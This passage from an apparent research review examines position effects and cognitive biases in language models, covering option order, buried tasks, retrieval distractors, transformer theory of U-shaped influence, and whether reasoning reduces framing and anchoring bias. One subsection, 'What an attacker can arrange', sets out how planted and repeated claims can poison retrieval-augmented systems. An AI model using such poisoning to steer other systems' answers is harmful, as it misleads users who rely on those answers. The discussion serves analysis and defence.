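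A single bias score can also hide how a model behaves. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, tested 41 open-weight models and versions of models on 12 benchmarks, rotating the options so that each one appeared once at every letter. An order-blind model with four options would then give each letter 25% of its answers. The researchers show that the unevenness of the actual shares is exactly a product:

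$$\text{unevenness} = \text{share of questions whose answer changes} \times \text{lean of those answers}$$

Both the unevenness and the lean are standard deviations across the letters. In an invented example, one model changes its answer on 20% of questions, and those answers fall 55% on A and 15% on each other letter. Its lean is 17.3 points, so its unevenness is 0.2 × 17.3, or about 3.5 points. A second model changes its answer on 60% of questions, and those answers fall 35% on A, with the rest spread evenly. Its lean is 5.8 points, so its unevenness is 0.6 × 5.8, also about 3.5 points. The second model is far less stable, but each unstable answer in the first is easier to push in a chosen direction.

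More accurate models changed their answers less often (correlation −0.95). Each model changed its answers mainly on questions where its top two options had similar probabilities.

The order of answer options seems to have little effect on reasoning models' scores, even on hard questions in English. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) shuffled the five options in questions from the American law school admission test and found no meaningful effect on the performance of eight reasoning models, including two small ones. Individual answers may still have changed, since gains and losses can cancel out.

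### A task buried in filler

In all these tests, it was clear which question the model had to answer, and only the evidence or the options moved. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, moved the question itself. They placed each of 50 school mathematics problems in about 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens of filler, either in the middle or at the end, just before the model's reply. The filler was other mathematics problems with worked solutions, similar problems without solutions, or ordinary prose from Wikipedia and the news.

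The table shows accuracy at the longest length, first with the problem at the end and then with it in the middle. The researchers ran the prose test only on the five older models.

| Model | Solved problems | Unsolved problems | Prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94% → 0% | 92% → 4% | 90% → 58% |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96% → 8% | 98% → 4% | 98% → 100% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 90% → 56% | 82% → 34% | 86% → 72% |
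| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | 98% → 98% | 98% → 76% | 98% → 96% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 98% → 92% | 96% → 60% | 98% → 96% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% → 68% | 84% → 30% | – |
| GLM-5.1 | 96% → 98% | 100% → 50% | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% → 96% | 100% → 82% | – |
| Kimi K2.6 | 94% → 96% | 98% → 64% | – |

With 50 problems per condition, a drop of 10 points could be chance, but many of these drops are far larger. For some models, the drop grew with input length. MiMo-v2-Flash's drop among solved problems was 12 points at 8,000 tokens, 24 at 32,000 and 88 at 64,000.

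The models had often solved the wrong problem. When the task was in the middle of the input, 76% of wrong answers across the five older models matched the answer to a filler problem, compared with 22% when the task was at the end. Some matches are coincidences, since the answers are often small whole numbers. But in one set of results with solved problems as filler at 8,000 tokens, every wrong answer from Qwen2.5 7B matched the answer to the last filler problem.

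The difference between the first two columns probably reflects how easy it was to tell which problem to solve. Among solved problems, the task was the only one without a solution, and three of the four newer models found it almost every time. That clue is gone when the other problems are unsolved too, and a person might also have to ask which one to solve. Some other clue presumably remained, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro still got 82% right. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that interference from similar questions might describe this result better than position does.

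Thinking doesn't reliably prevent the failure. It was on in three of the newer models and off in GLM-5.1, and the drops among unsolved problems didn't clearly depend on whether it was on.

The researchers then added a second copy of the task in an 8,000-token test, using the kind of filler each model handled worst. With one copy in the middle, MiMo-v2-Flash scored 22%. Adding a second copy in the middle raised this to 70%, while adding it at the end instead raised it to 98%. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 4%, 4% and 94%. In all nine models, adding a copy at the end brought accuracy to within 4 points of the score with the task only at the end.

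That recovery is largely to be expected, because a copy at the end recreates the condition in which the models already did well. It shows that they could do the arithmetic. At 64,000 tokens, two of the four models tested recovered fully, while Qwen2.5 7B and GLM-4.7-FlashX remained 10 and 12 points short, a difference of five or six problems.

Repeating the prompt can help even without filler. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) repeated whole prompts and found clear gains in 47 of 70 combinations of model and benchmark, and no clear losses. On a task about a list of names, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's score rose from 21% to 97%. The second copy lets a model process the early parts of the text after seeing the question. The benefit depends on how the model answers. In *Replay Before You Reply* (2026), repeating the question raised Qwen2.5 32B's score by an average of 3.1 points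 when it had to answer directly, but by only 0.7 with default prompts.

### Finding a fact and noticing a task

Li and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues can both be right because the models faced different problems. A question at the end specifies what to look for, so the model can compare each passage with it, regardless of position. When the task is in the middle, nothing at the end points back to it, and the filler may contain other tasks that look just as suitable.

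The prose results fit this explanation. Three of the five older models found the buried problem without difficulty when it was the only problem in the text. Qwen2.5 7B still dropped 32 points, so position alone can hurt a weaker model.

Standing instructions, which apply whatever the user asks, are a separate case. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) tested rules for coding agents at five places in a file and found no detectable effect of position, though the experiment could have missed a small one. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), models followed an instruction 26% of the time when it was in a tool's description and 65% when the prompt repeated it. The instruction's content explained four times as much of the variation as its position. Putting a request at the end of a long document still avoids a known risk, particularly if the document contains other questions.

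### Near the limit of the context window

Later studies often failed to find a dip in the middle. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, suggest that these studies used inputs that filled more of the model's window. They measured length as a share of that window:

$$L_{\text{rel}} = \frac{L_{\text{input}}}{L_{\text{max}}}$$

In six open models with context windows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, the effect of position depended on how much of the window the input filled. The dip in performance for information in the middle was clearest when the input filled no more than half the window. Beyond that, the advantage of placing information at the start faded, while the advantage of placing it at the end remained strong. With a full window, Llama 3 70B did best on reasoning questions when the relevant text came last and worst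 when it came first.

Other tests of long inputs gave similar results. *HELMET* (2024) found that models given up to 128,000 tokens mostly favoured the text nearest the end, and often did better with a fact in the middle than at the start. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes the end of the input as usually stronger than the start in large models, but reports a case in which it was weaker.

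The share of the context window that the input fills can't be the whole explanation, though. In the 2023 experiment, 20 passages took up about 2,900 tokens, which is roughly 70% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's window but less than 20% of its longer version's. Yet the two versions' accuracies differed by at most 0.3 points at each of the five positions. They may have been nearly the same model with different limits, in which case the lengths of its training inputs could matter more than the advertised maximum.

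Veseli and colleagues also separated finding a fact from reasoning with it. For each true-or-false question that required an inference, they asked a second question about a fact the inference needed. Depending on the model, 72% to 82% of inferences were right when the model got the fact right, compared with 35% to 52% when it didn't. The position of the text also mattered much less when the model got the fact right. Position therefore seems to interfere mainly with finding information, rather than with reasoning over long texts.

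### Position among real search results

Experiments on position usually move one useful passage among useless ones. Real searches also return passages that seem to answer the question but don't, and a good position can increase their influence too. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) called a passage a hard distractor if a model shown only that passage had more than an 80% chance of giving an answer when it should have said the passage didn't contain one. The better search methods returned at least one hard distractor in the top ten results for more than 60% of questions.

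The table shows Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy with five passages, depending on where the useful one stood.

| Other passages | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak distractors only | 80.8% | 79.0% | 79.2% | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Hard distractor in 3rd place | 75.1% | 73.8% | – | 72.4% | 76.7% |
| Hard distractor in 5th place | 72.9% | 71.5% | 71.6% | 73.2% | – |

Across the positions that can be compared, a hard distractor lowered accuracy by an average of 6.1 points when it was third in the input and 7.4 points when it was fifth. Most of the drop therefore came from including the misleading passage at all, and moving it from the least harmful position to the most harmful added only about 1 point.

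When the researchers used the top five passages from real searches, none of their ordering strategies did significantly better than random shuffling. With Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy ranged only from 74.3% to 75.5%. This is probably because a search program ranks both the best and the most misleading passages highly, so putting top results in the favoured positions gives both more influence.

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) found a larger benefit from ordering in long inputs. Reranking, a second pass that sorts search results more carefully, improved answers even when the amount of text was held fixed, and the gains grew with the amount of text. However, a better ranking can also bring in evidence that would otherwise have been left out, so position may not explain all of the gain.

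### What an attacker can arrange

A seller controls the order of claims on its own page and how often it repeats them, and has some influence over its search rank. In the attack *BiRD* (2026) examined, planted documents were concentrated at the top of the search results. But *DenialRAG* (2026) found that a planted passage's position among the five retrieved made little difference.

Repeating a claim may help an attacker more than placing it well. Retrieval systems usually cut pages into chunks, and *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026) notes that overlapping chunks can give the same claim several chances of being retrieved. A repeated claim can also outweigh a more credible source, as it did when invented reference tables conflicted.

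The seller doesn't control where the system splits the page, how many other passages it adds or where it puts the user's question, so a sentence at the top of a page can end up in the middle of the input. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) describes how chunking can break up a planted text and how reranking can remove it after the first search has found it.

Position has more influence when there is no single right answer. In the shopping tests, putting an unedited product description first helped it far more than rewriting it did. But the platform, rather than the seller, usually sets the order.

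## Why do models favour the beginning and end of their input?

Models favour the beginning and end of their input partly because of how their layers pass information from token to token. This effect is present before training. Position encodings and training data add further biases.

### How information reaches the last token

Most language models are transformers, which are neural networks built from a stack of layers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each layer updates every list. The model predicts the next token from the last token's list, so useful information from earlier in the input has to reach that list first.

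Attention is the step that moves information between tokens. For each token $i$, the model computes a score $s_{ij}$ for every token $j$ it may draw on, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Token $i$ then receives a weighted average of the information from those tokens. The sum stops at $i$ because the causal mask limits each token to itself and the tokens before it. Without the mask, a model learning to predict the next token could copy it from the input.

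A residual connection adds this average to the token's existing numbers instead of replacing them, so the token carries some of its own content into the next layer. Each layer also has a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately and so moves no information between positions.

### A toy model with four tokens

Suppose a model has four tokens and two layers, and gives equal weight to every token the mask allows. Leave out the residual connections for now. After the first layer, each token is a mixture of the original four:

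| | Share of token 1 | Share of token 2 | Share of token 3 | Share of token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New token 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New token 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| New token 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| New token 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

In the second layer, the last token averages these four rows. The influence of each original token on the output is therefore its column total divided by 4:

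- Token 1: (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 4 = 0.52
- Token 2: (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 4 = 0.27
- Token 3: (1/3 + 1/4) / 4 = 0.15
- Token 4: (1/4) / 4 = 0.06

Token 1 has the most influence because the first layer mixed it into all four tokens, while token 4 went only into itself. With a single layer, each token would have had an influence of 0.25.

Now add residual connections, so that each layer keeps half of a token's own value and takes the other half from the average. After the first layer, the four rows are (1, 0, 0, 0), (1/4, 3/4, 0, 0), (1/6, 1/6, 2/3, 0) and (1/8, 1/8, 1/8, 5/8). In the second layer, the last token keeps 5/8 of its own row and takes 1/8 of each of the others:

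- Token 1: 1/8 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/6) + 5/8 × 1/8 = 0.26
- Token 2: 1/8 × (3/4 + 1/6) + 5/8 × 1/8 = 0.19
- Token 3: 1/8 × 2/3 + 5/8 × 1/8 = 0.16
- Token 4: 5/8 × 5/8 = 0.39

The influences now form a U. The mask favours the start, and the residual connections protect the end.

The shape of the influence pattern depends on how much of its input each layer keeps. If each layer keeps half, the last token has less influence than the third with five or more layers, and with 24 layers the first token has 99.7% of the influence. If each of the 24 layers keeps 95%, the four tokens' influences are 0.30, 0.17, 0.13 and 0.40, so the pattern is U-shaped again.

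### A U shape before any training

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, solves this model for any number of tokens and layers. Let $M$ be the table of equal weights above, $\alpha$ the share of each update that comes from attention, and $H$ the number of layers. The influences on the output are the last row of:

$$\big[(1-\alpha)I + \alpha M\big]^H$$

For a long input without residual connections, the influence at relative position $x$, which runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, is:

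$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

With two layers, this gives 2.3 a tenth of the way through the input, 0.69 halfway through and 0.11 at nine tenths. Residual connections add a spike of size $(1-\alpha)^H$ at the last token.

The derivation assumes equal attention, which is reasonable for an untrained model because random weights produce scores close to zero. It also leaves out the feed-forward step and the rescaling of each token's numbers.

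To test the formula, Chowdhury took a 24-layer Qwen2 model with half a billion parameters, gave it random weights and fed it 2,048 tokens. Chowdhury then measured each token's influence by how strongly a tiny change to it would change the output scores. The resulting ranking of positions almost exactly matched the formula's ranking, with a correlation of 0.99. Two untrained GPT-2 models also showed the U-shaped pattern.

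Chowdhury then measured a fully trained copy of the Qwen2 model on 200 texts. The ratio of the highest influence to the lowest was about 100 before training and about 1,000 after it. Training also added sharp peaks. When the input consisted of 300-token excerpts from different documents, the peaks fell on the boundaries between excerpts, so the model had learned to respond to content as well as position. The larger ratio may partly reflect taller peaks rather than a weaker middle.

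The paper argues that the valley persists because middle positions also produce weaker learning signals, so the model learns to use them more slowly. That argument seems incomplete. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so what it learns about matching a question to a passage near the end can also help in the middle.

### Position encodings that fade with distance

Attention needs more than the mask to represent word order, so most models use a position encoding. Two common ones, ALiBi and RoPE, tend to favour nearby tokens. ALiBi lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. RoPE rotates the vectors used to compute the scores by an angle that depends on position, so that each score reflects how far apart the two tokens are.

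RoPE, which many researchers have blamed for the weak middle, can't explain the U-shaped curve in an untrained model, because rotating random numbers leaves them just as random. Chowdhury confirmed this by removing RoPE from the untrained Qwen2, which left the curve almost unchanged. Chowdhury also calls attempts to flatten position encodings a misunderstanding of the problem, but a test on random weights can't show what RoPE does after training.

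Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, worked out how a fading encoding combines with the mask. With ALiBi, a token's weight in one layer shrinks by a factor of $e^{-m}$ for every step of distance, so with $m$ = 0.1 it halves about every 7 tokens. But a distant token can also reach the output through many intermediate tokens, and the number of such routes grows with depth. After $t$ layers, the influence is greatest at a distance of roughly:

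$$d^* = \frac{t}{e^m - 1}$$

With $m$ = 0.1, the peak is about 95 tokens back after 10 layers and 190 after 20. An encoding that strongly favours recent tokens in each layer can therefore favour much earlier ones across the whole model. Under simplifying assumptions, RoPE shows the same trade-off with a much gentler fade.

These calculations leave out residual connections. Wu and colleagues prove that without them or a position encoding, all the influence ends up on the first token as layers are added. Real models don't behave this way, and the researchers call the discrepancy an open problem.

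### Three forces in trained models

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, address that problem by letting the share that comes from attention differ between layers. They estimate this share, $\lambda_t$ for layer $t$, from the size of the attention update relative to the values already there. In their theory, the causal mask moves influence towards the start with every layer, while stronger residual connections and encodings that favour recent tokens move it towards the end.

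The proofs assume that, on average, a later token gives no more of its attention to any opening stretch of the input than an earlier token does. When the researchers checked this in trained models, exceptions made up at most one in a million comparisons with ALiBi and 0.42% with RoPE.

They tested the theory on all 30 combinations of ten trained models, with 3 to 176 billion parameters, and three collections of text. Each input was 256 tokens long. The table shows the average error of three predictions. An error of 0.62 means the predicted influence would have to move by an average of 62% of the input's length to match the measured influence.

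| Assumed share of each update from attention | Average error |
|---|---|
| All of it, with no residual connections | 0.62 |
| Half of it in every layer | 0.60 |
| The share measured in each layer | 0.09 |

The second row fits the toy model, where keeping only half also failed once there were many layers. With 2,048 tokens, the measured shares still gave the best predictions, though sometimes by a small margin. For one BLOOM model, the error was 0.14 with measured shares and 0.15 with a fixed half.

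The evidence is strongest for the ALiBi models, because Herasimchyk and colleagues removed all content from their attention scores and predicted position effects using only the mask, the distance penalty and the measured residual shares. The same step would have removed RoPE's position signal too, so the predictions for RoPE models used averages of the trained models' own attention. The RoPE results show that the layers combine as the theory predicts, but they don't separate the effects of architecture from those of training.

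The researchers also changed six of the models by making every attention update 20% weaker or stronger. The theory correctly predicted the direction of the resulting change at both ends of the input in all 24 comparisons, although four of these changes were too small to distinguish from zero. The changes were generally smaller than predicted, probably because altering one layer also alters the attention in later ones.

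The U shape is still not inevitable. Herasimchyk and colleagues give a three-token example that satisfies their assumption, yet the middle token has 84% of the influence. Huan and Yuan (2026) reach a similar conclusion from a different mathematical model in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*. The causal mask can favour the start and residual connections can preserve a preference for the end, but the shape also depends on the trained weights, the output being measured and the data.

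### What the training data reward

A model may also favour the ends of its input because doing so helped in training. Nearby words usually predict the next word better than distant ones. *Understanding and Accelerating the Training of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) calls this the locality bias of natural language.

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in another paper titled *Lost in the Middle*, tested the idea by controlling what models had to remember. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. In one task, the model had to repeat the whole list in any order. In the other, it had to repeat the last one to seven items, so the final item was needed every time and the seventh from last only one time in seven.

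Models trained to recall the whole list recalled nearly all of it but tended to start from the beginning. Models trained to recall the last few items recalled the end best, which the task rewarded. When GPT-2 learned both tasks together, it recalled the beginning and end better than the middle, while the Llama model's recall stayed almost perfect at every position.

The preference for the start depended on the architecture as well as the data. A T5 model, whose encoder has no causal mask, showed no such preference after learning the whole-list task. An older kind of network that reads its input in order showed a strong one.

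Wu and colleagues found something similar in small attention-only networks. When the useful item was equally likely to be in any position, the networks favoured the start, and those with more layers favoured it more strongly. A U-shaped pattern appeared only when the training data favoured both the first and last positions. This is compatible with Chowdhury's finding of a U shape before training, because Wu's networks had no residual connections and the experiment measured correct answers rather than influence.

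### Attention sinks

In many models, the first token receives a large share of the attention regardless of its content, and researchers call such a token an attention sink. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the values this token passes on are unusually small, so it adds little to the result despite its large weight. The attention it receives therefore doesn't show that models make good use of the opening text.

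Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that this is what makes a sink useful. When a layer has no information to fetch, the model can direct its attention to the sink and avoid blending its tokens together too much. On this account, models learn to form sinks. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, instead trace sinks to a difference between positions that exists before training. Attention averages over one token at the first position and over many at later positions, so its output varies less at later positions. The two accounts are compatible if training makes use of this existing difference.

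Salvatore and colleagues tested whether attention sinks matter for recall by disrupting attention in the layers that had them. In the whole-list task, recall fell most for the first item and less for later items, with no significant change for the last few. Disrupting attention to other positions reduced recall only near those positions, so the first token seems to have a special role in these models. However, switching off attention in whole layers is a crude intervention, and a list of random nouns is very different from a set of web pages.

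### Layer by layer

In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) measured how much each position contributed to next-word prediction at every layer of GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Phi-2 and Llama 3 8B. They moved a 10-word window through each text one word at a time, so that every word they counted appeared once in each position.

In early layers, the last two words accounted for about 30% to 40% of the total, compared with 20% if all words counted equally. Their share rose with depth until the final layer relied almost entirely on the last word. The first two words mattered most in early layers, where their share passed 25% in Llama 3 and GPT-Neo. Scrambling the words hardly changed these profiles (correlation above 0.99), so the pattern doesn't depend on the text making sense.

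This result need not contradict the theories, in which depth favours the start, since the two methods trace different things. The theories follow each original token through all the layers, while Rahimi and colleagues measured which positions held the relevant information at a given layer. By the final layer that information has to be at the last position, even if it came from the first word, so the rise towards the end is partly built into the measurement. With windows of 50 words, the middle became weaker relative to the ends, but these inputs are still very short.

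### A test without the causal mask

Diffusion language models offer a way to check the role of the causal mask. They fill in a blank answer over several steps, and each token can draw on tokens before and after it. If the causal mask produces the preference for the start of the input, these models should not have that preference.

That is roughly what happens in Dream-7B. *Prefilling-dLLM* (Xiong, Han and colleagues, 2026) placed the relevant document at ten positions and tested 30 questions at each. Dream-7B answered every question correctly with inputs of up to 4,000 tokens. With 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, accuracy was highest when the document was near the answer and fell as the document moved further away, without recovering at the start of the input.

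*Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) also changed the question's position. Diffusion models did best when the relevant text was near the question, wherever the question was, so they favour text close to the question rather than text at the end of the input. Attention sinks also work differently in these models. According to *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025), the sinks often move between steps, and the models still perform well when researchers block them.

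The missing advantage at the start supports the mask theory. The fade with distance needs another cause, and position encodings and the locality of language are both candidates. But the comparison is imperfect because diffusion models also learn from a different task, and Dream began as a conventional model, which may be why it does somewhat better with text to the left of the blank. Dream was also trained on inputs only 2,000 tokens long, and the researchers had to stretch its position encoding to reach the lengths where the fade appeared, so some of the fade may be a failure to handle unfamiliar lengths.

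### If the bias is structural, why are the curves nearly flat?

An obvious objection is that many large models answer document questions almost equally well wherever the answer appears, even though every large model has a causal mask and residual connections. If the architecture weakened the middle of the input as much as Chowdhury's ratios suggest, models should be less accurate when the answer is there.

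This objection is flawed because influence and accuracy are different things. The theories describe how much an average token affects the output. To answer a question, a model only needs the relevant passage to stand out, and once it has found the answer, extra influence can't make that answer more correct. Attention weights grow exponentially with the scores, so a relevant token can overcome a large disadvantage in position. Suppose that, in a single layer, position alone gives a token at the start 100 times the weight of one in the middle, which is a lead of 4.6 in the score. If the middle token gains 7 points by matching the question well, its weight becomes $e^{7-4.6}$, or about 11, times that of the token at the start.

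In tests by Herasimchyk and colleagues, the base version of Qwen3 8B had a U-shaped influence profile, but position made little difference to Qwen3 8B's accuracy on English document questions. These results come from nearly the same model but different inputs, so they don't directly test how influence relates to accuracy. Both 2026 theories leave that question open. Chowdhury says that the influence scores don't measure retrieval, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection to future work.

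If this explanation is right, position should matter most when the content gives no reason to choose one option over another. In the example above, two tokens that match the question equally well would keep their 100-to-1 difference in weight. A task placed among similar tasks, or a choice between two near-identical products, is closer to this case than a factual question with one good passage.

### What training can offset

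Training can improve a model's use of information in the middle of its input, as training on long texts did for Hunyuan-A13B in *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*. *Make Position Uninformative* (2026) targets the bias directly with a training method called exchangeable self-distillation, which raised accuracy in the middle by up to 18 points. Average accuracy and accuracy at the worst position improved in all 12 comparisons, and the gap between positions shrank significantly in nine. Three of the curves of accuracy by position became statistically indistinguishable from flat. The gains carried over to sets of 30 documents although training used only sets of 20, as one would expect if a model applies the same learned skill at every position.

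The correction was incomplete. With 20 documents and one of the prompts, the U disappeared, but accuracy then rose towards the end of the input. Reducing RoPE's rotation within the documents flattened this slope but deepened the U in the original model. So position encodings do matter in trained models, and a change that reduces position bias in one version of a model can worsen it in another.

These results concern accuracy, but nobody has yet shown that training removes the underlying difference in influence between positions. Ordinary training left it in place in Chowdhury's small Qwen2 model, and Chowdhury leaves open whether training aimed at particular positions would remove it. An experiment could settle this by measuring influence before and after such training, then testing the same model on questions where several passages fit equally well.

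## Does longer reasoning protect a model?

Longer reasoning protects a model well when it can work out the answer, and much less reliably when the question calls for a judgment. Two 2026 studies seem to disagree. In one, reasoning models (models trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering) hardly responded to the order of the options or to whether the amounts were gains or losses. In the other, they were no less biased than ordinary models. Both studies included GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference.

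### Three gambles

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people risky choices between two options. The study used only three basic pairs of options. In one, Option A is an 80% chance of winning $5,000 and Option B is a sure $3,500. Each pair also had a loss version with the same amounts and probabilities. The researchers varied the order of the options, the explanation they asked for, and whether they stated the probabilities or showed a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. Each model answered the resulting 324 questions ten times each.

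The benchmark was a chooser who always takes the higher expected payoff. Option A is worth 0.8 × $5,000, or $4,000, so this chooser takes it over option B, a sure $3,500. In the loss version, A costs $4,000 on average, so the chooser takes B. The choices of the three reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated with this benchmark at 0.86 to 1. The correlations were below 0.5 for the four commercial conversational models and 0.14 for people. Reversing the order of the options barely affected the reasoning models but often changed the conversational models' choices.

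The gain-loss result is harder to interpret. With $p$ as the share of answers that choose Option A, the study's score is:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \text{average of } \left|\,p_{\text{gain}} - (1 - p_{\text{loss}})\right|$$

Winning $5,000 and losing $5,000 are different outcomes, so this isn't framing in the sense of the disease problem. A model scores well by switching options when gains become losses, as the benchmark chooser does. But someone who follows the textbook human pattern, taking the sure gain and then gambling to avoid the sure loss, also gets a perfect score, as does someone who tosses a coin every time. This may be why people looked more consistent than the conversational models, a result that surprised Ge and colleagues. The correlations are better evidence that the reasoning models calculated the payoffs in both versions.

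Pairs of open models suggest that mathematical training accounts for the difference. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, behaved like the other conversational models, while its mathematical version was close to the benchmark chooser. Checkpoints from the training of Olmo 3 suggest that the difference arises early, when the model learns from worked examples. But such training changes both how well a model calculates and whether it calculates before choosing, and these comparisons can't separate these two effects.

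### Thirty workplace decisions

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested seven models on 30 managerial scenarios from an existing benchmark, five for each of six biases. The biases were anchoring, framing, loss aversion, availability (relying on examples that come easily to mind), confirmation bias and escalation of commitment (persisting with a failing plan because one has already invested in it). Each scenario had a control version and a version with the biasing cue. The models answered on a 7-point or 11-point scale, ten times per condition, for a total of 12,350 calls.

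If $\mu_C$ and $\mu_T$ are the average answers without and with the cue, and the scale has $n$ points, the bias score is:

$$s = k \cdot \frac{\mu_T - \mu_C}{n - 1}$$

The factor $k$ is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the usual human direction. For example, if a high anchor raised the average answer on an 11-point scale from 4.0 to 5.6, the score would be 1.6/10, or 0.16. Kraishan also analysed the absolute value of the score, which counts a shift in either direction as bias.

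The study varied the maximum number of thinking tokens it requested. The table shows the average number the models actually used.

| Requested maximum | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 (thinking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Only Claude's amount of thinking clearly followed the requested limit. The service that relayed the requests turned GPT-5.1's three nonzero limits into a single effort setting, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the limit and couldn't switch thinking off. Kraishan therefore measured the amount of reasoning by the tokens each model actually produced. For the comparison without thinking, the study used separate non-reasoning models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families.

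Average bias, ignoring direction, was slightly higher with reasoning in all four model families. GPT-5.1 scored 0.299 with thinking on and 0.243 with it off, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.275, compared with 0.249 for the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3. The average difference across the families was 0.031, with a 95% interval from −0.010 to +0.074. That difference could be chance, but the interval suggests that reasoning reduces average bias by 0.010 at most. Bias also didn't reliably fall as models used more tokens. In Claude, which provides the cleanest test, it stayed about the same from no thinking to roughly 800 tokens.

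Anchoring was the only bias that matched the human direction in every model, with an average score of +0.163. Framing had the opposite effect to that seen in humans in every model, with an average of −0.336, or more than three points on an 11-point scale. Loss aversion was also reversed, with a score of −0.586, but results varied so much across the five scenarios that its interval extended just above zero.

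Kraishan then asked the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering the anchoring questions. This lowered the anchoring score for all five questions and in five of the seven models. The average reduction was only 0.015, less than a tenth of the anchoring effect, and it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The experiment also had no control instruction, such as restating the names in the scenario, so any extra step before the answer might have lowered the score too. Restating the numbers takes little extra computation, so it is worth testing further, but this result doesn't establish it as a defence.

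### Why do the results differ?

The best-supported explanation is that the answer can be calculated in Ge and colleagues' task but mostly not in Kraishan's. A model can compare two of Ge and colleagues' gambles with a few multiplications, and the order of the options doesn't change the result. Kraishan's scenarios require estimates and trade-offs, so a model can reason at length without finding anything that rules out the cued answer.

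Results in Ge and colleagues' study fit this explanation. The expected value is harder to work out from a list of past payoffs than from stated probabilities. With such lists, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 stayed fairly close to the benchmark chooser, but most of the smaller open reasoning models moved far from it.

Two other studies also suggest that longer reasoning does not reliably protect a model from framing. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, Payne (2025) placed risky choices in contexts such as a business merger, a career and a sports championship, and found no systematic difference in framing effects between thinking models (o3 and a thinking version of Claude 4) and the others. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* found that gain and loss wordings shifted high-stakes advice in all seven models it tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model that Ge and colleagues had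 classed as consistent.

The two studies also score some behaviour differently. Kraishan points out that a chooser who maximises expected value would produce the reversed result on loss aversion. Ge and colleagues treat that behaviour as rational, while Kraishan's measure of size counts it as bias. Loss aversion is one of six biases, and its score of 0.586 contributes about 0.1 to an overall average of roughly 0.3. So about a third of the "bias" in Kraishan's study may be the same behaviour that made models look rational in Ge and colleagues' study.

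Reasoning length is a weaker explanation. Ge and colleagues capped each output at 1,024 tokens. If that cap included reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 reasoned less in their study than in Kraishan's, where it averaged about 1,600 tokens. GPT-5.1's 118 tokens may have been too few for a difficult judgment, but DeepSeek-R1 did no better with many more. Neither study tested very long reasoning, and Kraishan's data stop at about 3,400 tokens per scenario.

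Both studies also rest on very few problems. Ge and colleagues resampled the models' repeated answers, which shows that the answers to these three gambles are stable but not that other gambles would give the same pattern. Kraishan correctly treats the scenario as the unit of analysis, but five scenarios per bias can establish only large, uniform effects. Having so few problems makes it hard to generalise from either study, though it doesn't explain why GPT-5.1 calculated so consistently in one and shifted so much in the other.

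I would be especially cautious about the reversed framing effect. The models in Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment answered without thinking, and most showed a large framing effect in the human direction. Kraishan used an existing benchmark, and the benchmark's creators had also reported human-like biases. The reversal may still be real. Kraishan's models are mostly newer, and in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* the effect also reversed in one edited scenario. But a mistake in the direction factor, or in flipping the scale for items that require it, would also produce a uniform reversal. Kraishan has released the data, so someone could check this. If the reversal is real, a test that counts only human-like shifts would wrongly classify these models as resistant to framing.

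### Does the written reasoning mention the cue?

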